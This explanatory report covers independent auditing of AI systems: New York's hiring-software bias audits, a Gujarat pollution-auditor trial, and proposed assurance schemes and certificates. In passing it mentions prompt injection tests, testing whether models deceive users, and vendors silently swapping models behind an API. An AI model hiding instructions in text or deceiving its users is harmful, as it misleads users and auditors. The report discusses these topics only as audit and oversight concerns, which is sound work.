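If the software puts forward 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 30% / 50% = 0.6. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Black women. They don't have to calculate it by age or disability.

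Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that the city's guidance doesn't require employers to act on an audit's results. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 and keeps using the tool complies with this law, though it may be violating others.

The law also doesn't require auditors to check whether the tool selects good workers. Software that picked names at random from a large pool would have impact ratios close to 1, the best possible result, but would be useless to the employer. A low ratio doesn't prove that a tool is unfair, because one group may have more of the experience that the job needs. To determine whether the tool is unfair, an auditor would have to know how well the people hired did their jobs, and the law doesn't require anyone to collect this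 information.

Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue that this comparison can't reliably detect bias because it ignores most of the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The two shares are equal, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview.

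Chance can also distort a small employer's audit results. Suppose a perfectly fair tool gives every applicant a 30% chance of selection, and 20 men and 20 women apply. One group's impact ratio will fall below 0.8 about 60% of the time by chance. With 2,000 men and 2,000 women, that would almost never happen. Sharing an audit with other firms reduces this problem, but a tool that treats the other firms' applicants evenly may not treat the small firm's applicants evenly.

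The rules also leave a lot to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether to audit the software alone or the whole hiring process, how the auditor gets access to the system, or what evidence to collect. A buyer who compares the published ratios of two products can't easily tell whether a difference comes from the products, the applicants or the auditors.

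### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

Nobody outside these companies knows how many of them used a tool that the law covers, so neither figure is a compliance rate. The 18 audits would mean 45% compliance with the audit requirement if 40 companies used such a tool, but only 9% if 200 did. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has posted nothing and an outsider can't tell whether it is breaking the law or exempt from it. More audits appeared over time, and at least 116 were public by early November 2024.

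In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. DCWP received only two complaints about these tools in that time, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found one likely reason for the low number when they made test calls to the city's 311 helpline. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

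DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Some of the 17 might not hold up on closer investigation. If all of them did hold up, DCWP had caught about 6% of them.

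The city gave the job of enforcing the law to DCWP. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then its commissioner, told the council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had provided no new resources to fill the gap. The city's technology office advised DCWP on the rules, but the Comptroller found that DCWP didn't consult the office when reviewing companies' audits.

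### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, help from the technology office, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and demonstrations of the tools. But it refused to study why it received so few complaints, to set up ways of finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified. Although it had hardly looked for evidence of violations, DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

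Those answers came from the previous leadership. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over in early 2026, and the new mayor has given DCWP more money, more staff and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. Still, his staff must divide their time between hiring software and other issues, including hidden fees, personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

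The law seems unchanged. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still described it as in effect, with significant gaps in enforcement. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) only orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. A bill that council member Julie Won introduced in May would create an AI office inside DCWP. The office would handle complaints and recommend enforcement, but would not impose penalties itself.

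### Why so few employers published audits

Many employers may have been exempt. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, reports that the law's scope changed late in the drafting. According to Fisher Phillips, employers can stay outside the law if human managers play the predominant role in decisions. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the audits, and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition so far that most companies considered their tools exempt. Other employers may have stopped using the tools, as the title of Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) suggests, and they would not be breaking the law either.

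Each employer decides whether the rule applies to it, and the city rarely checks. A recruiter who lets the software's score outweigh everything else can describe the score as one factor among several. Consumer Reports' *New Research* calls this discretion a major issue.

Because enforcement relies on complaints, an employer can wrongly claim an exemption with fairly little risk. An applicant who gets no notice doesn't know that software was used to reject her, so she doesn't know to complain. Employers that ignore the law entirely may therefore attract fewer complaints than those that post a notice but get a detail wrong, so the small number of complaints is not evidence that employers are complying.

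Publishing an audit can also carry more legal risk than not publishing one. The fine is $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and it can apply daily. A year of daily $1,500 fines would come to almost $550,000, but employers have little reason to fear this if the city seldom checks for violations. A published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. Wright and colleagues, quoted by Consumer Reports, suggest that a company's lawyers might consider breaking Local Law 144 the safer choice. Ogletree Deakins warns that a recent amendment to the state's human rights law adds to the risk of using a tool after an audit has shown unequal results.

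If employers do hold back bad results, the published audits will make hiring software look fairer than it is. Wright and colleagues suspected this because other research suggested that many tools fall short of the federal 0.8 threshold.

The narrow definition and weak enforcement are the best-supported explanations. Legal risk is plausible too, but employers who hide an audit for that reason are unlikely to admit it. The city could learn much more by choosing 100 employers at random and having each show how its recruiters use software. If nearly all were exempt, the council would need to widen the definition. If many were using covered tools without an audit, DCWP would need to enforce the existing law, which allows it to investigate without waiting for a complaint.

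### The auditors' defence

Auditors can reply that the impact ratio is only the legal minimum and that a good audit goes further. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by auditors who have published reports under the law, agrees that mathematics alone can't capture the effects of algorithmic bias, so its audit also covers governance and risk assessment. These parts could reveal, for example, that nobody at the company is responsible for the tool, or that nobody has considered how it might harm applicants. However, a fixed formula leaves an auditor less room to flatter a client than a general opinion would.

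Companies that sell audits have an interest in defending them, but some have criticised the law. Filippi and colleagues worked for one such company, Holistic AI. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe problems their company, Eticas, had when it built software to run the required tests, including problems with the data and with which groups the audit covers. Better tests would bring these companies more work, but the example of the 20 interviews shows that the flaw in the median measure is real.

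The defence is weaker in practice because no employer has to buy the longer audit. An employer that only wants to comply can hire whichever auditor charges least to calculate the required ratios. Groves and colleagues also found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and an auditor who can't get enough data for the minimum audit is unlikely to get enough for a longer one. Wider proposals for AI assurance would make governance checks part of the standard.

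### What the employer and the applicant learn

Suppose the owner of a small shop is thinking of buying hiring software. A vendor's audit can show her whether the tool selected men and women at similar rates at other companies, which she could not learn from her own few hires. She can also refuse to buy from a vendor that has no audit.

She still won't know whether the tool finds good staff, or how it treats older and disabled applicants. She can't easily judge the audit either. DLA Piper tells employers not to assume that a vendor's audit meets the law's requirements, and suggests having lawyers review it. A large company can afford that, but the shop owner would have to pay a lawyer to check the auditor's work.

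The applicant learns less. If the employer complies, she finds out that it will use software to help assess her and how different groups have fared under that software in the past. She can't tell from a ratio of 0.95 for women whether the tool misread her own CV. If she objects, she can ask for another process, which the employer may refuse, or give up on the job. SHRM reports that Wright and colleagues concluded the law has very limited value for job seekers.

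The published audits are more useful to researchers, journalists and lawyers, who can compare many of them and question the employers. But each audit is on an employer's own website, where it can be hard to find. The city could require employers to file their audits in one public register. It could also require employers that use hiring software without an audit to file a short statement explaining why they are exempt. DCWP could then check a random sample of these statements instead of waiting for complaints from applicants who don't know that employers used software to assess them.

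## The Gujarat experiment on who pays the auditor

When clients choose and pay their own auditors, as in New York, the auditors have a reason to please them, just as pest advisers on commission have a reason to recommend spraying. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of having someone else choose and pay the auditor. The researchers ran it in the Indian state of Gujarat with the state's Pollution Control Board, which regulates about 20,000 industrial plants.

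### How plants bought their audits

According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the audits began after farmers sued the state in 1995 for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court ordered highly polluting plants to commission an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, whose team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state pollution board.

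The system had safeguards on paper. Team members needed relevant degrees, the board recertified each team every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could also strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

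### Four changes

The trial covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of them to the treatment group and left the other 240 under the old system.

The researchers assigned each plant in the treatment group an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept. They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, regardless of what the auditor reported. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days later. These colleges weren't allowed to audit plants of this class, so they weren't competing for the work.

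In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

### Readings just below the limit

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The clearest results are for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gas, which have a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants, and above the limit at only 7%.

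The colleges found 19% of plants just below the limit and 59% above it, which counts against two explanations for the cluster that don't involve fraud. Cleaning chimney gas costs money, so plants might have done just enough to stay legal, or the government might have set the limit at a level that most plants could just meet. In either case, the colleges would have found the plants' real emissions just below the limit.

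The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors could have produced this pattern by writing down a number just below the limit for every plant, which would save them the cost of measuring. If they had only wanted to flatter clients, they would have had no reason to make clean plants look dirtier.

Across all pollutants, the colleges found about 56% of readings at these plants within the limit, but auditors reported about 85%. Duflo and colleagues use the difference, 29% of readings, as their estimate of false reports of compliance. In the treatment group, that estimate was about 80% lower, or roughly 5% of readings. Some auditors in this group still made readings look better than they were. They reported particulate readings just below the limit at 39% of treatment plants, while the colleges found such readings at 14%.

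Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing bad auditors with better ones.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. Plants in the treatment group emitted on average 0.21 standard deviations less than the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives this as a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

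The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The average fall in pollution depends on a few control plants with extremely high readings. The researchers had good reasons to think these readings were real, but when they capped the top 1% of readings, the average fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than 50% seldom received a closure warning or had their electricity cut off, while those at more than ten times the limit faced one of these penalties in over 70% of cases. Honest reports changed what a plant did only when it risked a severe penalty. By the same reasoning, making audits of hiring software more honest would achieve little in New York unless the city acted on them.

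### Which change mattered

The researchers tested the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. So the trial doesn't show that changing who pays the auditor is enough on its own.

It probably isn't. The researchers estimated that measuring honestly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than making up the readings, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old price. So unless someone might check, a typical auditor could make more money by taking the higher fee and still inventing the numbers. Repeat visits wouldn't be enough either if plants could keep hiring the most lenient auditor. Random assignment at the old price would leave auditors without the money to do the work.

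There is some separate evidence for two of the parts, accuracy pay and the repeat visits. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the treatment group jumped 0.26 standard deviations above its earlier trend, with no similar jump at the other plants. But the researchers didn't randomise when accuracy pay started, so something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence on repeat visits is tentative. After the colleges rechecked a plant under the old system, its audit firm reported more accurately at other plants under that system, perhaps because it realised they could be rechecked too.

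The new audits cost about $900 each, compared with $480 under the old system. Duflo and colleagues estimated the total extra cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive, partly because they counted what plants spent on pollution equipment but not the cost of running it. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the colleges started colluding with the auditors.

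### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat visits in 2012, but needed the High Court's permission and didn't start until January 2015. Software now picks each plant's auditor at random, and the plant pays a fixed fee. But as of 2019, the repeat visits hadn't begun, and officials were looking through the audit reports. 3ie suggests the board may have lacked staff or money, or that existing auditors may have resisted. J-PAL's account of the reform doesn't mention the missing visits.

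Without repeat visits, an auditor can take the fixed fee, skip the measurements and accept a payment from the plant as well. The statewide system may still be better than the old one, but we can't tell from the trial, which didn't test this version.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national audit rules that also require auditors to be assigned at random. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and another clause lets a project's owner assign an audit, so it isn't clear how many audits will be randomly assigned. Someone also still has to punish violations, and Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that almost half of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant.

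### Could someone recheck an AI system?

AI researchers have cited the Gujarat trial since at least 2022, when *Outsider Oversight* used it as evidence that audits are more accurate when the audited company doesn't pay. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the organisations that assess advanced AI are funded by philanthropy and by AI companies. They suggest that insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay instead. They don't choose between these options because there is so little evidence, and they cite Gujarat as one of the few exceptions.

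Paying AI auditors from a central fund would be easier to copy than the repeat visits. Those visits worked because two inspectors who measure the same chimney should get about the same number, and the law specifies which numbers are too high. Most questions about AI safety have no such agreed limit. Brundage and colleagues write that no generally accepted criteria for auditing the most advanced systems are detailed enough. Two honest experts may therefore disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Paying auditors to match a second opinion would encourage them to guess what the second expert will say, and would penalise an auditor who found a fault that the second expert missed.

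Paying for accuracy would work better for checks on doses than for checks on timing, because Digital Green's reviewers agreed more often about doses.

The second inspector also has to test the same system as the first. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 online language model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. At that rate, fewer than 2% of services would change in any ten days, the usual gap between visits in Gujarat, but over a year there would be about one change for every two services. A recheck within about ten days is therefore realistic, but a yearly certificate would often describe a model that the vendor had since altered. A farm chatbot may change more often, because its vendor can also edit the instructions and documents given to the model.

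If the two inspectors get different scores, the auditor may have lied, but the vendor may also have changed the system. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that some providers might quietly send part of their traffic to a cheaper model, and that honest ones also alter a model's output through undocumented settings. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect changes from a model's text output alone, using prompts whose answers change greatly after even a tiny change to the model. The inspectors could run such a test on the day of the audit and again on the day of the recheck. If it found no change, a large gap in scores would suggest that the auditor was the cause. However, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites research that found software-only checks unreliable when a provider swaps in a very similar model.

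Chance also affects the scores, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. One audit with a higher score than its recheck is little evidence of dishonesty, but an honest auditor's errors should go in both directions about equally often. If the inspector rechecks 20 audits, an honest auditor has only about a 0.6% chance of scoring higher than the inspector on 16 or more.

Inspectors could also use bunching to decide where to look. If many published impact ratios for hiring software were just above the federal threshold of 0.8, inspectors should recheck those ratios. As in Gujarat, the cluster alone wouldn't prove false reporting, because vendors might have adjusted their tools until they passed.

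### Getting in the door

Gujarat's board could have a plant closed and its water and electricity cut off for failing to submit an audit, though roughly 30% of plants in the trial still didn't submit one in a given year. AI companies mostly take part in outside assessments voluntarily and negotiate the terms. They can also refuse to let an assessor see their next model. An auditor paid from a central fund would still depend on the company for access, and so have a reason to go easy on it.

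A public body could appoint the auditors. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) expects this to reduce conflicts of interest but cause delays, and warns that private auditors may get less access than the public body would. Random assignment also requires auditors who can do each other's work. In Gujarat, dozens of certified firms made the same measurements. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of the most advanced AI, and many of their organisations specialise, so a random draw could assign experts on biological weapons to test whether a model deceives its users.

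These problems are much smaller for some of the products that farms, clinics and small firms buy, because a second inspector can repeat part of the audit without the vendor's help:

| What the auditor reports | How a second inspector could check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers to a fixed set of questions | Ask the same questions through an ordinary user's account | The vendor may have learned the questions |
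| Impact ratio of hiring software | Recalculate it from the same applicants' records | The employer supplies the records |
| Whether clinic software logs what users do | Perform some actions and read the log | Rare failures |
| Whether a company manages risks well | Interview staff and read the documents again | Experts may disagree |
| Whether a model has hidden faults | Repeat the tests on the model itself | The vendor controls access |

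An AI system's answers to a fixed set of questions are the closest match to a pollution reading from a chimney, as long as agronomists have agreed on the right answers beforehand and the inspector adds some questions the vendor hasn't seen.

Rechecking a fifth of an auditor's work, as in Gujarat, wouldn't cost much. If an auditor marked 3,000 answers from a farm chatbot, a second inspector would re-mark 600, which would take about 50 hours at five minutes each. A university without a chatbot of its own could do the rechecking, and a levy on vendors or a shared clearinghouse for AI evaluations could pay for it.

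## Independent assurance for organisations that deploy AI

An assessor has to examine a housing agency as well as its software to find out whether the agency had a good reason to use AI at all, whether its caseworkers understand the software's output, and whether anyone knows how to switch it off. Re-marking a sample of a chatbot's answers can show whether an auditor scored them honestly, but it can't answer these questions.

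Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, describe a method for independent assurance that they designed at Carnegie Mellon University and tried at a company and a public agency. They distinguish assurance from auditing, by which they mean mostly examining a system's results after launch to find what is wrong with them. Assurance also covers how people chose, built and introduced the system. It can begin before the system exists, and it ends with advice on how to improve.

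### Interviews, documents and 82 grades

The assessor comes from outside the team responsible for the system and first finds out who did what. The framework names six groups: leaders, designers, developers, deployers (here, the staff who test the system and fit it into people's work), end users, and the people its decisions affect. A chart shows how much responsibility each group has at each stage, so the assessor knows whom to question most closely about a topic such as the data.

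She then interviews people from these groups about each stage of the system's life, from the decision to use AI through data collection, model building, testing and launch to monitoring. She asks, among other things, who takes responsibility when something goes wrong. She also collects evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory, such as the data, the code, the model and the team's documents.

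Next she gives the system two grades on each of 41 topics, one for the process people followed and one for the outcome. Each grade is lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. A team is lagging on process if it has never considered how to respond when its system harms someone. To be industry-leading on outcome, it needs automatic alerts, a tested way to return to an earlier version, and a log of incidents.

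The grades lead to one of four ratings, both for each stage and for the system as a whole:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The assessor didn't get enough access to judge |
| 2 | Enough access, but the system falls short of baseline expectations |
| 3 | The system meets the baseline but hasn't shown that it meets best practice |
| 4 | The system meets best practice |

The report also recommends what the organisation should do to raise each weak grade by one level.

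The lowest grade decides the result, so a single "lagging" among the 82 grades limits the whole system to a 2. If an organisation has a 99% chance of avoiding that grade on each item, and the items are independent, its chance of avoiding it on all of them is 0.99^82, or 44%. At 95% per item, the chance is less than 2%. Ratings of 2 would probably be common. A system with no plan for dealing with harm would get the same rating as one whose team kept no accessible record of how it monitored results, and an adopter would have to read the individual grades to tell them apart.

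### Two trials

The first trial was at a private company with more than 1,000 employees, where a team had built a tool to label business documents for further processing. Kim and colleagues interviewed four people who had worked on the tool. The second trial was at a public agency, also with more than 1,000 employees, which was testing a tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed seven people there, including three end users.

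A leader at the company said the business had pushed for the tool because it wanted to show that it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was feasible. A designer said the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". The intended users disliked the tool in testing, and the company never deployed it. An assessor who had spoken to those users at the start might have saved the company most of the cost.

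At the agency, one end user wanted to know how the tool would affect people who needed housing, but could not get concrete information. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, so some of the earlier teams' knowledge was lost. The same end user found it hard to answer questions about work done long ago.

These are useful findings, and an interviewer who can't read code could have made them. But the trials were easy tests of the method. The company had already abandoned its tool, so the people who worked on it knew it had failed and had probably thought about why. The same problem would be harder to notice before launch, when everyone hopes the tool will work. There was also no list of known faults to compare the findings with, so the trials can't show how many problems the interviews missed.

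The bigger gap is in the evidence about outcomes. Kim and colleagues didn't collect the data, performance figures or documents for either system, although their method calls for them. Under their rules, if an assessor can't grade a topic for lack of access, the rating drops to 1. That rule seems to apply to outcome grades on their own, in which case both systems should have received a 1. The researchers describe the trials as exploratory and say a proper test would follow organisations for years and compare them with others.

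Nobody interviewed the people who needed housing. One end user, who knew them first-hand, thought they might not understand the questions at all.

Six specialists in assurance, auditing or governance also heard a short presentation of the method. Most thought it was sound and easy to learn, but none had tried it, and the researchers had found them through professional contacts. One, a lawyer at a large car company, couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment. Three said the method would need changes for companies that use a model someone else built.

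Most small adopters are in that position. If a clinic hired an assessor to examine its note-taking software, she could interview the doctors and the receptionist, but the vendor would hold the model, the data and the test results. Unless the vendor cooperated, she would have to give a rating of 1. The clinic would learn something about the vendor from that rating, but not whether the notes were accurate.

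A Carnegie Mellon centre and a federal standards agency helped fund the research. PwC, which sells assurance, sponsors the centre. NTIA's *Facilitate internal and independent evaluations*, part of a US government report on AI accountability, quotes PwC urging that companies be required to disclose outside assurance or say that they had none. The research's conclusion that organisations need outside assurance favours PwC's business, though nothing suggests that PwC influenced the findings.

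### What one assessment might cost

Kim and colleagues leave the cost to future research, but their trials allow a rough estimate. Seven interviews of an hour and a half, with two assessors present, take 21 hours of the assessors' time. Awarding 82 grades at 15 minutes each takes about 20 hours. If studying the data, code and documents and writing the report takes another 100 hours, the total is 141 hours, or about $28,000 at $200 an hour. The researchers would ideally repeat the assessment after every stage, which could bring the total to around $140,000 for five stages.

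The hourly rate and the 100 hours are guesses, but even half the total would be too much for most small adopters. If a clinic pays $3,000 a year for its software, a $28,000 assessment would cost more than nine years of fees. The new audits in Gujarat cost about $900 each because inspectors knew in advance what to measure.

Small adopters could afford an independent assessment if they split the cost of the work that is the same for all of them. Suppose assessors spend 100 hours on the vendor's data, model and tests at $200 an hour, and 500 clinics use the product. The $20,000 cost comes to $40 per clinic. Someone would still have to check how each clinic uses the software, but half a day with the staff would cost about $800 at the same rate, and less if a regional adviser were already visiting. The vendor could instead pay for the shared work and add the cost to its price, though it would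 then be choosing its own assessor.

### Britain tries to build a market

Other proposals focus more on who should carry out assessments than on how. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, set out to help private assurance firms grow. It counted more than 524 companies in the UK market, worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It projected that this value would grow by about 30% a year, to more than £18.8 billion by 2035, if barriers to adopting AI came down.

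The roadmap expresses the hope that outside firms will serve organisations that lack the expertise to check AI themselves, which is what a small adopter needs. But these firms made up a fairly small part of the market. A business owner who can't judge an AI product would also have to choose between assurance firms without being able to judge their work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and discusses the case for making it a profession. With a shared qualification, she could at least see which assessors had met a common standard.

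The government had its own economic aims for assurance, which were to create a new export industry and speed up the adoption of AI. Assurance that gives buyers confidence serves these aims better than assurance that often leads them not to buy.

The government that wrote the roadmap left office in 2026, and the official website now labels the document historic, as it does with policy papers from former governments. The label doesn't prove that ministers have dropped the plan, but a small firm can't count on a scheme whose status is unclear.

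### American verifiers and a clearinghouse

In the United States, many proposals rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that would certify AI models against specific claims or requirements. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the digital rights nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, finds support for outside assessment in recent state laws, bills in Congress, executive action and calls from industry. Some proposals would require audits of particular uses of AI, some would set up a single body to test models, and others would place outside assessors inside AI companies.

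*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. One pitfall is that verifiers might compete for business by being lenient, so a public body would have to check their work and be willing to remove any that are too lenient.

Before the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934, investors had no standardised way to verify companies' claims, according to fathomai's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*. Financial auditing then gained shared accounting rules, licences for accountants and an oversight board over several decades, often in response to crises such as the collapse of Enron. AI verifiers could copy these institutions much faster than accountants invented them, but they would still need agreed rules to check AI systems against.

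Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed setting up an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The talks followed an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who suggested a body like the one through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The companies know more than anyone else about how to test their models, but they would be helping to design the test that they have to pass.

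The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse so that AI companies would not choose their own auditors. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The memo compares this with car crash tests and the auditing of public companies. The federation is a nonprofit with no evident commercial stake, although the accredited auditors would gain a steady income.

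This is close to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat, except that plants there had to submit audits. AI companies would opt in, so a company that expected a bad result could stay out. The clearinghouse would also need something like the trial's repeat visits.

The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and therefore proposes that private auditors do the testing under government oversight. But political pressure on agencies could also affect the clearinghouse, especially its decisions about which auditors to accredit.

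The proposal is mainly about the models that developers release, but the clearinghouse could also cover products built on them. At $28,000 each, 500 assessments a year of software for farms, clinics and small firms would cost $14 million, less than a twentieth of Cooperative Extension's main federal grants.

### Accountants and an insurer sell a certificate

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) are piloting a certificate. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that they describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as answering customers' emails). It should launch fully in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

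The AICPA's new AI assurance combines two existing standards, as The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) explains. For a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines how a company protects its customers' data and keeps its service running. AIUC-1 is AIUC's standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional approval to audit against AIUC-1, says AIUC updates the standard every quarter to keep up with new AI abilities and incidents.

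In August 2026, KPMG (2026) announced that one of its AI tools had gone through more than 900 technical tests for an earlier AIUC-1 certificate. The tests covered invented answers, high-risk subjects, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to make the AI misbehave. If a tool passed 900 tests, a failure rate above about 0.3% would be unlikely. But if there were 90 tests for each of ten problems, passing them all would only make a failure rate above about 3% unlikely for each problem. An adopter who cares mostly about one problem should ask how many tests covered it.

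Accountants are suited to parts of this work because they hold licences, follow rules on independence and know how to check whether a document supports a claim. In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, an AICPA manager says they are well placed to meet the demand for trust in AI. The AICPA has an interest in promoting this view, since it publishes the magazine and its members would earn the fees. An accountant can check that a vendor tested its farm chatbot and kept the results, but would need an agronomist to judge whether the doses were right.

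AIUC has more interests to balance. Schellman, a large auditor of computer security, describes AIUC's business as certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. AIUC's founders came from Anthropic, and the company developed the standard with a law firm and two security organisations. An unsigned wiki page, *AIUC-1*, says AIUC issues the certificate after an accredited auditor such as Schellman gathers the evidence and reports on it. If that is right, AIUC makes the final decision on a certificate it sells.

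Insuring the tools it certifies could make AIUC stricter. Suppose an insurer earns $30,000 from certifying and insuring a tool, and would have to pay $2 million if the tool caused serious harm. If the chance of that is 1%, the insurer would pay out $20,000 on average and still make a profit. At 3%, the average payout would be $60,000, so the insurer would do better to refuse the tool. An auditor who is paid a fee and bears none of the losses doesn't have this reason to refuse.

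But an insurer counts only the losses its policy covers. If Wu has no legal claim against the company behind his app, his ten hectares of dead sesame would cost the company's insurer nothing. The standard may also reflect who helped write it. Schellman says AIUC's consortium includes more than 60 security leaders from large companies. A farmer stands to lose more from a wrong dose than from the prompt injection that worries a bank.

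The schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Who is examined | Who chooses and pays | Standard | Who checks the assessor | What an adopter receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon framework | One AI system and the people around it | Left open | 41 topics, graded twice | Nobody yet | Ratings and recommendations |
| UK roadmap | Any system a firm wants checked | The firm buying assurance | Varies | Undecided | Depends on the firm |
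| Verification organisations | Mostly AI models | Varies by proposal | Specific claims or requirements | Varies by proposal | A certificate |
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | Mainly developers' models | Clearinghouse chooses, industry fees pay | Still to be written | Clearinghouse, under government oversight | Audit results, if published |
| AICPA and AIUC | A company's AI system or agent | The company seeking the certificate | SOC 2 and AIUC-1 | Accreditation and licensing bodies | A certificate |

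### Audits of the companies that build models

A farm chatbot usually consists of a large developer's model, plus instructions, documents and an interface that a smaller company has added. An audit of the developer might find that the model has dangerous abilities or could be stolen, but it wouldn't reveal that the smaller company had loaded an out-of-date pesticide label. An audit of the chatbot could find that error but would probably miss a hidden fault in the model. Adopters need both kinds of audit, although one audit of a developer can serve every product built on its model.

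The audits that have drawn the most attention in Washington are of AI developers. In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for all AI), a set of voluntary commitments that provides for independent assessments.

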